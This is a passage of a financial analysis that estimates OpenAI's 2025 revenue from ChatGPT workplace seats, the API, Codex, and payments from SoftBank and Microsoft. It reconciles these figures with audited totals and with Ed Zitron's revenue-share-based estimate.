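ChatGPT Team, the plan for smaller organizations, cost $25 per user per month with annual billing or $30 with monthly billing, according to OpenAI. The company renamed it ChatGPT Business on August 29, 2025, without changing the price, according to its *ChatGPT Business Rename FAQ*. By 2026 a standard seat cost $20 or $25, so using those prices for a 2025 estimate would make it about a fifth too low.

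OpenAI negotiates the price of Enterprise with each customer and doesn't publish one. Redress Compliance's *What ChatGPT Enterprise Actually Costs in 2026* estimates $45 to $75 per user per month, with a median of $60. Redress advises companies on software contracts, so it sees some real prices, but its clients may not be typical. The estimate is also for 2026, and prices may have been different in 2025.

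The average price per seat depends on how many seats are on each plan. OpenAI hasn't disclosed this, but its growth figures show that Enterprise's share of seats rose by about three quarters in the year to November 2025. Enterprise seats grew ninefold, while all seats grew about fivefold, from roughly 1.4 million to 7 million. If Enterprise had 25% of seats in November 2024, it had about 44% a year later.

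Enterprise's share of seats can't have been much below a fifth in November 2025. At least 150,000 people already had Enterprise at the start of 2024, and nine times that is 1.35 million, or 19% of the 7 million seats. This assumes that the number of Enterprise users didn't fall during 2024, which seems safe because total seats were growing so quickly.

The table uses two average prices per seat. The lower one, $25, is the price if every seat is a Team or Business seat billed annually. The higher one, $40, is the average if three out of seven seats cost $60 and the rest cost $25.

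| | Average seats | Revenue at $25 a month | Revenue at $40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.87 million | $0.26 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 2025 | 4.22 million | $1.27 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Increase | 3.35 million | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

At these prices, workplace subscriptions account for 11% to 17% of OpenAI's $9.37 billion increase in revenue. Nearly all of that contribution came from growth in seats, as it did with consumer subscriptions. A shift toward Enterprise would add to it, but the table doesn't capture this because it applies the same price to both years.

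### Discounts and education seats

Large customers often paid less than these prices. In June 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had started discounting Enterprise subscriptions for customers who agreed to spend on its other AI products. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s discount war with Microsoft sparks enterprise shakeup as partners become rivals* reported discounts of 10% to 20% for customers who bought tools such as Codex or committed to more API use. If every Enterprise seat in the $40 estimate had such a discount all year, revenue would be $0.13 billion to $0.26 billion lower, but Redress's median may already reflect some of these discounts.

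Bundles also make subscription revenue harder to separate from API revenue. Under American accounting rules, a company generally spreads a discount on a bundle across the products in proportion to their separate prices. Suppose a customer buys seats and API use together for $80,000, when the seats alone would cost $60,000 and the API use alone $40,000. OpenAI would normally record $48,000 of subscription revenue and $32,000 of API revenue, even if its salesperson described the whole discount as a cut in the price of seats.

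Education seats can be far cheaper. According to public records cited in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, California State University paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users for the first half of 2025, or about $8 per user per month. It then paid $15 million for 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026, or $2.50 per user per month.

California State alone could have distorted the seat count. If OpenAI counted the university's 500,000 users as seats, they made up a tenth of the 5 million it announced in August 2025 and a quarter of the increase since June. OpenAI named the university as a customer in the same sentence as that total. But the university would have contributed only about $9 million to 2025 revenue, because half of its $15 million contract fell in 2026. At $25 a seat per month, it would have contributed $81 million.

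It's unclear whether OpenAI counted all 500,000. By September 2025, people had activated only about 140,000 accounts across the university system, according to The Orion, a student newspaper at one of its campuses. OpenAI told PYMNTS in 2024 that its total referred to paid seats, which suggests that unused ones count too, but later announcements use both "seats" and "users".

Other universities paid more. UC Davis paid $240 a year, or $20 a month, for each faculty or staff license until a new contract lowered the price to $144 a year. By December 2025, OpenAI had sold more than 700,000 licenses to about 35 American universities and "well over a million" worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Has Sold 700K ChatGPT Licenses to American Colleges*, which cites Bloomberg.

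If education seats averaged half a million over 2025 and cost $5 a month, workplace revenue would be $0.12 billion below the estimate based on $25 per seat per month, or $0.21 billion below the one based on $40. Discounts and education seats both lower the total, so workplace subscriptions probably brought in closer to $1.5 billion than $2 billion.

### API revenue in 2024

The Information reported that the API's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion in March 2024, three times its level in mid-2023. The figure came from someone who had seen internal numbers.

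FutureSearch, a forecasting company that uses AI models in its research, estimated about half that amount. It divided OpenAI's $3.4 billion of annualized revenue in June 2024 into four parts, using public data and guesses where data was missing.

| Product | Annualized revenue, June 2024 | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $1.9 billion | 7.7 million subscribers |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $714 million | 1.2 million seats |
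| API | $510 million | |
| ChatGPT Team | $290 million | 980,000 seats |

When a reader pointed out The Information's figure, FutureSearch replied that it was not completely implausible but would imply an odd growth curve. FutureSearch estimated that subscriptions and smaller sources brought in about $2.2 billion at the start of April. Another $1 billion from the API would bring the total to $3.2 billion, leaving only $0.2 billion of growth before the middle of June, compared with $1.2 billion in the first three months of the year.

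OpenAI's seat counts, some of which came out later, weaken this objection. FutureSearch assumed 2.2 million workplace seats in June 2024, but OpenAI had 600,000 in April and just over 1 million in September, so the June count was probably about 780,000. At FutureSearch's average price of $38 a month, those seats would bring in $0.36 billion a year instead of $1.0 billion. That leaves about $1.15 billion of the $3.4 billion for the API and smaller sources, which fits The Information's report much better than FutureSearch's estimate does.

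Estimates of API revenue for the whole of 2024 differ. An internal OpenAI forecast from that September, reported by The New York Times, put revenue from businesses using its technology outside ChatGPT at $1 billion. But projections from early 2025, which The Decoder took from The Information, show only about $0.5 billion from the API in 2024 and $3.5 billion from ChatGPT. The API and ChatGPT figures in those projections add up to $4 billion, more than the audited total, so at least one is too high or loosely rounded.

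Friar's statement that consumers supplied 75% of revenue in 2024 also points to a low figure for the API. It leaves $0.93 billion for all business sales, and subtracting workplace subscriptions leaves only $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for everything else, including the API. A range of $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion for API revenue in 2024 allows for both sets of evidence.

### API growth in 2025

The early-2025 projections for 2025 included $2 billion in revenue from the API, $8 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions and $3 billion from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Information reported that SoftBank had promised to pay OpenAI $3 billion a year for its products.

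The projected total of $13 billion was almost exactly right, but the breakdown by product probably wasn't. Consumers paid about $8 billion for ChatGPT in 2025, and workplaces paid more in addition. If the forecast for ChatGPT covered both, it was too low by at least $1 billion, and the API and agents together must have fallen short of their forecasts by a similar amount. In that case, the revenue target that ChatGPT reportedly missed would have been a later, higher one.

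Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview near the end of 2025 that the API business had grown faster that year than ChatGPT, whose revenue, including workplace plans, at least tripled. If he meant revenue, the API's more than tripled, to over $1.5 billion if it was $0.5 billion in 2024, or over $3 billion if it was $1 billion. But Altman gave no figures, and he may have meant growth in customers or tokens.

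In January 2026, Altman wrote on X that the API had added more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in the previous month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. The article points out that this figure covers only growth, so the API's total revenue remains unknown.

The growth Altman described had little effect on revenue in 2025, because an extra $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. Even if all of that growth happened in December, at a steady pace, it added about $40 million to the year's total.

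An increase of $1 billion in one month suggests that the API was already large. Annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion. If businesses supplied 40% of it, and 8 million seats brought in $25 to $40 each a month, then the API and other business sales accounted for the remaining $4.7 billion to $6.2 billion. Adding $1 billion to that in a month would be growth of 16% to 21%. From a base of $2 billion, it would be growth of 50%, which is much harder to believe.

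The API may also explain part of the jump in revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by an estimated $1.4–2.0 billion from the third quarter to the fourth. Consumer subscriptions supplied about $0.35 billion of that increase. Workplace seats rose from an average of 4.9 million to 7.1 million, which added another $0.17–0.26 billion. That leaves $0.8–1.5 billion of the increase not explained by subscriptions or seats.

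If the API had added $1 billion of annualized revenue every month since the summer, it would have brought in about $0.75 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Altman presented that pace as remarkable in January, so the API probably grew more slowly in the earlier months. Some of the jump therefore seems to have come from partners or one-time deals, unless the quarterly estimates are wrong.

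### Tokens and prices

API revenue equals the number of tokens customers use, in millions, multiplied by the average price per million.

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce revenue. If the average price halves while revenue triples, customers must be using six times as many tokens.

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Altman said that the API was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI said the rate had passed 15 billion by March 2026, which amounts to about 7.9 quadrillion tokens a year. Each $1 in the average price per million tokens would bring in about $7.9 billion a year at the March rate and about $3.2 billion at the October rate.

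The average price is unknown and could vary greatly with the models customers choose. Sacra lists prices for March 2023 and October 2026, which the table applies to 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Total cost | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $360 | $32.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | $2 | $10 | $30 | $2.73 |
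| GPT-6.1 Sol, with 90% of input cached | $2, or $0.10 if cached | $10 | $12.90 | $1.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.14 |

Cached input is text that a customer has sent before and the system can reuse, such as instructions repeated at the start of every request. Coding agents repeatedly read the same files, so much of their input can be cached. With 90% of the input cached, the average price on GPT-6.1 Sol falls by more than half, although the list price stays the same.

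At an average price of $0.14, the March 2026 volume would bring in $1.1 billion a year. At $2.73, it would bring in $21.5 billion, which is impossible because OpenAI's total annualized revenue was a little over $25 billion and most of it came from consumers.

OpenAI's other figures narrow this range. If businesses supplied 40% of $25 billion in revenue, and 9 million seats cost $25 to $40 a month, about $5.7 billion to $7.3 billion came from the API and other sales. Divided by the token volume, that is an average of $0.72 to $0.93 per million tokens. The true average was probably lower, because some of this revenue came from licensing and other sources. Friar said in January 2026 that serving a million tokens cost cents, so OpenAI could still have made money at these prices.

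At the October 2025 volume and the same average prices, API revenue would be $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion a year. But customers may have paid more per token in October than in March, and their total usage for 2025 can't be calculated from a single rate. The March calculation also assumes that paying customers used all 15 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't said whether the count includes free trials, traffic from its own products or use through Microsoft's Azure, where OpenAI receives only part of what customers pay. If a third of the tokens earned OpenAI nothing, the average price of the rest would be 50% higher. OpenAI also hasn't said whether 15 billion was an average or a peak.

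Other usage figures are even less helpful for estimating revenue. In *The state of enterprise AI*, OpenAI reported that the average organization's use of reasoning tokens through the API had risen about 320-fold in a year. OpenAI bills these tokens as output tokens. But reasoning models were new at the start of that year, so usage grew from almost nothing.

Reasoning had grown to about half of enterprise users' workloads by September 2025, according to Business Insider. A customer who switches to a reasoning model may pay for many more tokens per answer, which offsets at least some of the fall in the price of each token. Sacra makes a similar point about coding agents and background tasks.

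### Codex

Codex had no revenue line of its own in 2025. People mostly used it through their ChatGPT plans, so OpenAI would have counted what they paid as subscription revenue, some of it from consumers. Companies that built on the same models through the API paid by the token. The discounts EMARKETER describes suggest that some large customers agreed to buy Codex in addition to their seats.

Codex use grew quickly, but too late to add much to 2025 revenue. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that usage was up tenfold since August. Weekly users reached 1.6 million in late February 2026, more than triple the number at the start of the year. A month later there were 2 million, up fivefold in three months. In April *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) reported 3 million, up more than fivefold since the start of the year. These figures imply that Codex had around half a million weekly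 users at the end of 2025.

If all of these users had subscribed only for Codex and paid $20 a month throughout the fourth quarter, they would have brought in $30 million. Even at the Pro price of $200 a month, the total would have been $300 million, about 3% of OpenAI's revenue increase for the year. Most of these users probably weren't on Pro, and many would have paid for ChatGPT even without Codex.

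The effect seems to have been larger in 2026. According to a headline in The Information, Codex boosted revenue in the first quarter of that year. Rolfes is more skeptical and argues that OpenAI would have disclosed Codex's revenue if it were competitive. But OpenAI doesn't disclose revenue for ChatGPT Enterprise or the API either, and most Codex revenue is hard to separate from subscription revenue.

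### Market share and revenue

Surveys of business spending seem at first to contradict the rapid growth in OpenAI's business revenue. Rolfes reports market shares from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys companies about their use of AI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic appears to be ahead of its competitors.

| Company | Share of enterprise spending on language models, about 18 months earlier | First quarter of 2026 |
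|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 24% | 40% |
| Google | 12% | 21% |
| Other | 14% | 12% |

Rolfes links to Menlo's report for 2025 and describes the 2026 data as interpolated, so the newer shares probably reflect the end of 2025 more than a fresh survey. Rolfes also doesn't say how many companies Menlo surveyed or whether the spending includes ChatGPT seats. If the spending is mainly on API use, the shares are weak evidence about workplace subscriptions, which made up perhaps a third of OpenAI's business revenue.

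A company's sales are its market share multiplied by the size of the market. If OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, its sales still rose as long as the market grew by more than 85%.

Anthropic's revenue suggests that the market grew much more than that. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $9 billion around the end of the year. If Anthropic's sales grew ninefold while its market share rose from 24% to 40%, the market grew about 5.4-fold. OpenAI's sales in that market would then have grown 2.9-fold, even though it lost nearly half its share.

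This check is rough because Anthropic's revenue includes some consumer subscriptions and the survey period is longer than the year in which its revenue grew ninefold. The two companies also count some sales through cloud partners differently, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) identifies as the biggest difference between their revenue figures. Still, a company's share can fall while its revenue rises rapidly.

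The survey might help explain why OpenAI began offering discounts in June 2025, since a company losing share has a reason to lower its prices. The Information suggested the falling cost of running the models as another reason, because AI companies could pass some of the savings on to large customers.

### Comparison with the business total

Workplace subscriptions at $25 to $40 a seat and the $2 billion forecast for the API add up to $3.3 billion to $4.0 billion for 2025. Management's percentages imply $3.9 billion to $5.2 billion, so the two ranges overlap only between $3.9 billion and $4.0 billion.

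Subtracting workplace subscriptions from management's total gives a better idea of the API's possible size, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, from management's percentages | $0.93 billion | $3.9 billion to $5.2 billion | $3.0 billion to $4.3 billion |
| Workplace subscriptions | $0.26 billion to $0.42 billion | $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion |
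| API and all other business revenue | $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion to $4.0 billion | $1.4 billion to $3.3 billion |

The API's revenue growth, shown in the last row, accounts for 15% to 35% of OpenAI's total increase, probably more than workplace subscriptions do. If the API had already brought in $1 billion in 2024, as the internal forecast suggests, its growth would be smaller, between $0.9 billion and $3.0 billion.

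The API's contribution to the increase can't be isolated from these figures because the remainder also includes licensing income, one-time deals and whatever SoftBank bought besides seats. SoftBank and Microsoft paid OpenAI $1.17 billion in 2025, and if all of it belongs in the last row, the API brought in only $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion. At the bottom of that range, API revenue would have barely grown, or even shrunk, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's statements. An increase of $1 billion to $2 billion from the API is plausible, but how much of the remainder is API revenue depends on what the two partners were paying for.

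## Payments between OpenAI, SoftBank and Microsoft

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to Zitron. If the combined $1.17 billion all counted as revenue, it made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year and at most 12.5% of the $9.37 billion increase.

Microsoft was already paying OpenAI in 2024, so the two companies' share of the increase is lower than 12.5%, which counts all of their 2025 payments as growth. In mid-2024 The Information reported that 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, then $3.4 billion, came from its cut of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models through Azure. That is $170 million a year. If Microsoft paid that much in 2024 and SoftBank paid nothing, the two companies account for 10.7% of the increase.

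Zitron writes in his article only that the companies "paid" these amounts, but in a social media post he calls both revenue. The difference would matter if, for example, SoftBank paid in December 2025 for services that OpenAI delivered in 2026. The amounts are more likely to be revenue, because companies usually disclose related-party transactions at the amounts recorded in their accounts.

### What SoftBank bought

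In February 2025 SoftBank Group (2025) announced that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. It planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise to employees across its companies, including the chip designer Arm and the Japanese mobile operator SoftBank Corp. It would also deploy "Cristal intelligence", a system that connects OpenAI's models to a company's own data and software so that AI agents can do office work. SoftBank Corp. alone planned to automate more than 100 million workflows.

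In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI only 29% of the $3 billion a year it had promised. The late start explains little of the shortfall, since eleven months at the promised rate would still have come to $2.75 billion.

Zitron doesn't say what the $867 million bought, but most of it can't have gone to ChatGPT seats. At $60 a month, Redress Compliance's median price for Enterprise, $867 million would pay for 1.2 million seats for a year, many times the number of people SoftBank employs. The rest presumably went to the customized system, API use or development work.

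Sales to other Japanese companies contributed little, if anything. SoftBank and OpenAI had agreed to sell the customized system through a joint venture, but they didn't launch the venture until November 5, 2025, and they planned to offer the system to customers in 2026, according to SoftBank Group's launch announcement (2025). SoftBank Corp. would use the system first. If the $867 million includes payments from the venture, some of that money came from a company that OpenAI half owns.

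The timing of SoftBank's payments could help explain the jump in OpenAI's revenue at the end of the year, but Zitron gives no dates for them. Consumer subscriptions and workplace seats don't account for $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion of the rise from the third quarter to the fourth. SoftBank's money would account for more than half of that amount if OpenAI earned nearly all of it after the November launch, but almost none if OpenAI earned it evenly from February onward.

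### An investor that is also a customer

SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in OpenAI in April 2025 and another $22.5 billion on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Its payments for OpenAI's products equaled about 3% of that $30 billion.

*OpenAI, adding it up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its largest investors. Unlike ordinary customers, who buy a product only if it seems worth the price, investors also benefit if the purchase makes the company look more successful.

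In SoftBank's case that benefit could be larger than the purchase. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in the autumn of 2025, about 38 times its revenue for the year. At that multiple, an extra dollar of revenue would add $38 to OpenAI's valuation and about $4.20 to the value of an 11% stake. SoftBank could therefore gain on paper even from software it had no use for, as long as other investors valued its payments as highly as any other revenue. (Its stake was smaller than 11% until the last week of the year.)

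The counterargument is that SoftBank bought real services. Under accounting rules, an investment isn't revenue, so OpenAI could record SoftBank's money as revenue only if it delivered something in return. SoftBank Group reported in November that it had created about 2.5 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. That number suggests employees were using the product, but it comes from the buyer, and a custom GPT can take only minutes to make.

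SoftBank's low spending suggests that it was not trying to inflate OpenAI's revenue. It had already announced that it would spend $3 billion, which gave it a ready excuse to spend that much, but it spent less than a third of that amount.

The concern applies less to Microsoft, which charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, 57 times what it paid OpenAI. Without either company's payments, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would still have been $11.9 billion, 3.2 times its total 2024 revenue.

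### The revenue share

In 2025 OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue from ChatGPT and the API, according to a report by The Verge that Zitron quotes in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share With Microsoft*. Microsoft owed OpenAI 20% of its revenue from Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft also shared roughly 20% of Bing's revenue with OpenAI.

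OpenAI therefore earned much less revenue when a business bought its models from Microsoft than when it bought them directly from OpenAI. The table shows what happens to $100 of a customer's spending if each company records its own sales gross and its partner's sales net.

| | Customer buys from OpenAI | Customer buys from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $100 | $20 |
| OpenAI's payment to Microsoft | $20 | None |
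| Left for OpenAI before other costs | $80 | $20 |

Microsoft also charges OpenAI for the computing behind direct sales, so OpenAI's profit differs by less than the table suggests. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether Azure sales are among the partner sales it reports net, but reporting them net would make sense if Microsoft signs the contract, bills the customer and is responsible for the service.

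A business that moved from Azure to OpenAI's own API without spending any more would increase its contribution to OpenAI's revenue fivefold. Some of the API's growth in 2025 could have come from such switching. Microsoft's payments fell from about 5% of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2024 to 2.3% in 2025, as they would if businesses had switched. In May 2026 The Information reported that businesses had bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft over the previous three years. But new customers choosing OpenAI from the start could equally explain both facts. Neither company has published how many customers switched.

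The terms changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. The rate stayed the same, but Microsoft said that OpenAI would make its payments "over a longer period of time", Zitron notes.

A larger change came in April 2026, when a new agreement ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Microsoft had been paying a share on the OpenAI products it resold through its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still owes Microsoft a 20% revenue share through 2030, Quartz (2026) reports, capped at a total of $38 billion, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Generates $30 Billion From OpenAI-Related Business, More Than Doubling Investment* (2026). These changes came too late to affect 2025 revenue.

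### What the $303 million may represent

If the $303 million was all revenue share at 20%, Microsoft's 2025 sales of services covered by the agreement were about $1.5 billion. In that case, reporting those sales gross would have made OpenAI's revenue about $1.2 billion higher.

Sales of $1.5 billion are plausible. Stocktwits' *Microsoft’s OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* reports The Information's estimate that Microsoft earned about $30 billion from OpenAI-related business between 2023 and 2025, including $23 billion from renting Azure servers to OpenAI. The other $7 billion came from OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's own sales of products that use the models. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, its payments for 2024 and 2025 would total $3.35 billion, leaving up to about $3.65 billion for Microsoft's own sales over the three years.

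The $303 million may also include other payments. Microsoft could have paid a license fee to use the models in its own products, or bought ChatGPT seats. If so, its sales through Azure were less than $1.5 billion. The sum could also be the net of what the companies owed each other, in which case Microsoft's full share was larger.

Even if all $303 million is counted as growth, Microsoft's payments account for only 3% of the increase in OpenAI's revenue. If Microsoft paid $170 million in 2024, its payments grew by $133 million, which is 1.4% of the increase.

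### Zitron's earlier estimate

In November 2025, seven months before he published the audited totals, Zitron used the revenue share to estimate OpenAI's revenue. He had obtained documents listing how much Microsoft received from OpenAI under the agreement each quarter. He assumed each payment was 20% of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter, so he divided it by 0.2. Microsoft received $454.7 million in the first half of 2025, which gives an estimate of $2.27 billion in revenue for that period.

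| Period | Payments to Microsoft | Revenue by Zitron's method | Revenue from other evidence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.70 billion (audited) | 33% |
| January to June 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion (shareholder disclosures) | 47% |
| July to September 2025 | $411.1 million | $2.06 billion | $3.4 billion to $3.7 billion (estimated from later growth) | 40% to 44% |

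The results for the first nine months of 2025 add up to $4.33 billion. Zitron wrote that he couldn't see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion by year-end. In April 2026 he explained that it would have needed $8 billion in one quarter, according to *Credit Where Credit Is Due*.

The estimate that OpenAI earned only $4.33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2025 is untenable given the audited total of $13.07 billion for the year. It would mean that OpenAI earned $8.74 billion in the fourth quarter. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, so it would have fallen by about 35% while every other indicator was rising. The same method also misses a third of the audited revenue for 2024.

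In his original article, Zitron wrote "at least" before most of these figures, and as minimums they were correct. In April 2026, he mistakenly treated them as estimates of total revenue when he accused every other story of massively inflating OpenAI's sales.

In November he had suspected that OpenAI measured annualized revenue in some creative way. That could have explained a high run rate, but not the $4.3 billion that OpenAI reported to its shareholders, which was six months of revenue and not annualized.

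Zitron's June 2026 article reports the $13.07 billion without mentioning his earlier estimate, and he doesn't appear to have reconciled the two since. In August, he responded to Microsoft's disclosure of its revenue from OpenAI by arguing that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's computing bill, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. That criticism of Microsoft's growth is not evidence of how much OpenAI's customers paid.

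### Why the estimate was too low

One explanation is that the documents list net payments. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft had already subtracted the revenue it owed OpenAI from its figures. For example, if OpenAI owed $100 million and Microsoft owed $30 million, the documents would list $70 million, and dividing that by 0.2 would give revenue of $350 million instead of $500 million.

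This could account for most of the 2024 gap. Twenty percent of that year's revenue is $740 million, which is $246 million more than the documents list, and OpenAI's share of Azure sales was running at about $170 million a year. But it can't account for the $405 million gap in the first half of 2025 unless the $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI in all of 2025 is itself a net figure.

Another possibility is that OpenAI pays some time after it earns the revenue. *Unpicking OpenAI's real revenues* (2025), from the newsletter Exponential View, argues that the two companies probably have to agree on a quarter's revenue before OpenAI pays, often 30 to 90 days later. Each payment would then be based on revenue from one or two quarters earlier, when OpenAI was much smaller.

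The payments fit OpenAI's revenue well if they lag it by two quarters. The four payments from July 2024 to June 2025 total $761.7 million, which would put 2024 revenue at $3.81 billion, 3% above the audited figure. The payment for the third quarter of 2025 would imply revenue of $2.06 billion in the first quarter of 2025, compared with an estimate of $1.9 billion based on later growth figures.

But when revenue grows this fast, figures that are always too low by a similar percentage look much like correct figures that arrive late, so the good fit doesn't prove there was a delay.

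Zitron rejects the explanation. He updated his article to say that the documents use accrual accounting, which records each amount in the quarter it belongs to, regardless of when OpenAI pays. His statement is stronger evidence because he had seen the documents, unlike the newsletter's author.

OpenAI paid Microsoft some time after receiving its bills. At the end of 2025 it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, equal to 77 days of that year's charges. A delay of about a quarter would be realistic if the leaked figures were cash payments, but we can't tell from the debt whether they were.

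The table applies both corrections to the first half of 2025. The delayed versions use payments from April to September instead of January to June.

| Correction | Revenue, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $2.27 billion |
| Add back half of Microsoft's $303 million | $3.03 billion |
| Add back all of it | $3.79 billion |
| Assume payments came one quarter late | $3.30 billion |
| Assume a one-quarter delay and add back half of the $303 million | $4.05 billion |
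| Disclosed to shareholders | $4.3 billion |

A combination of the two could explain nearly all of the gap. But if Zitron is right about accrual accounting, something else must have lowered the payments.

The first-half figure would fit a 20% share if almost half of OpenAI's revenue were exempt, but the agreement covered ChatGPT and the API, which brought in nearly all of that revenue. A rate of about 11% would also fit, although The Verge and the source behind Quartz's report both put it at 20%.

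### Checking the revenue share against the audited costs

If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of all its 2025 revenue, it owed $2.61 billion. Only two of the categories in which OpenAI recorded its charges from Microsoft are large enough to include that amount: research and development, at $10.59 billion, and cost of revenue, at $6.05 billion. It was probably recorded under cost of revenue, because it rises with sales. That would leave $3.43 billion in that category for computing and anything else Microsoft supplied to serve customers.

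The figures are therefore consistent, but this is a weak test because any rate up to 46% would fit within $6.05 billion, and Zitron's article doesn't list the revenue share separately.

His earlier documents can't be used to calculate the missing revenue share either. They list $8.67 billion of OpenAI spending on Azure for inference (running its models to produce answers) in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than the $6.05 billion for the full year, so subtracting one from the other would give a negative revenue share. OpenAI may have recorded some inference as research or marketing, or the two sets of documents may define inference differently.

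OpenAI could instead have deducted Microsoft's 20% share before reporting its $13.07 billion in revenue, in which case customers paid about $16.3 billion in 2025. Subscriber counts make this unlikely. Multiplying them by subscription prices gives somewhat less consumer revenue than OpenAI's percentages imply for a total of $13.07 billion, and a larger total would widen the gap.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, and was still owed $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). This provides a rough check on the $17.2 billion OpenAI recorded for calendar 2025. Microsoft's figure is 40% higher, a believable increase for a period ending six months later, given how quickly OpenAI's computing costs were growing. It combines the revenue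 share with computing, so it can't be used to calculate OpenAI's sales.
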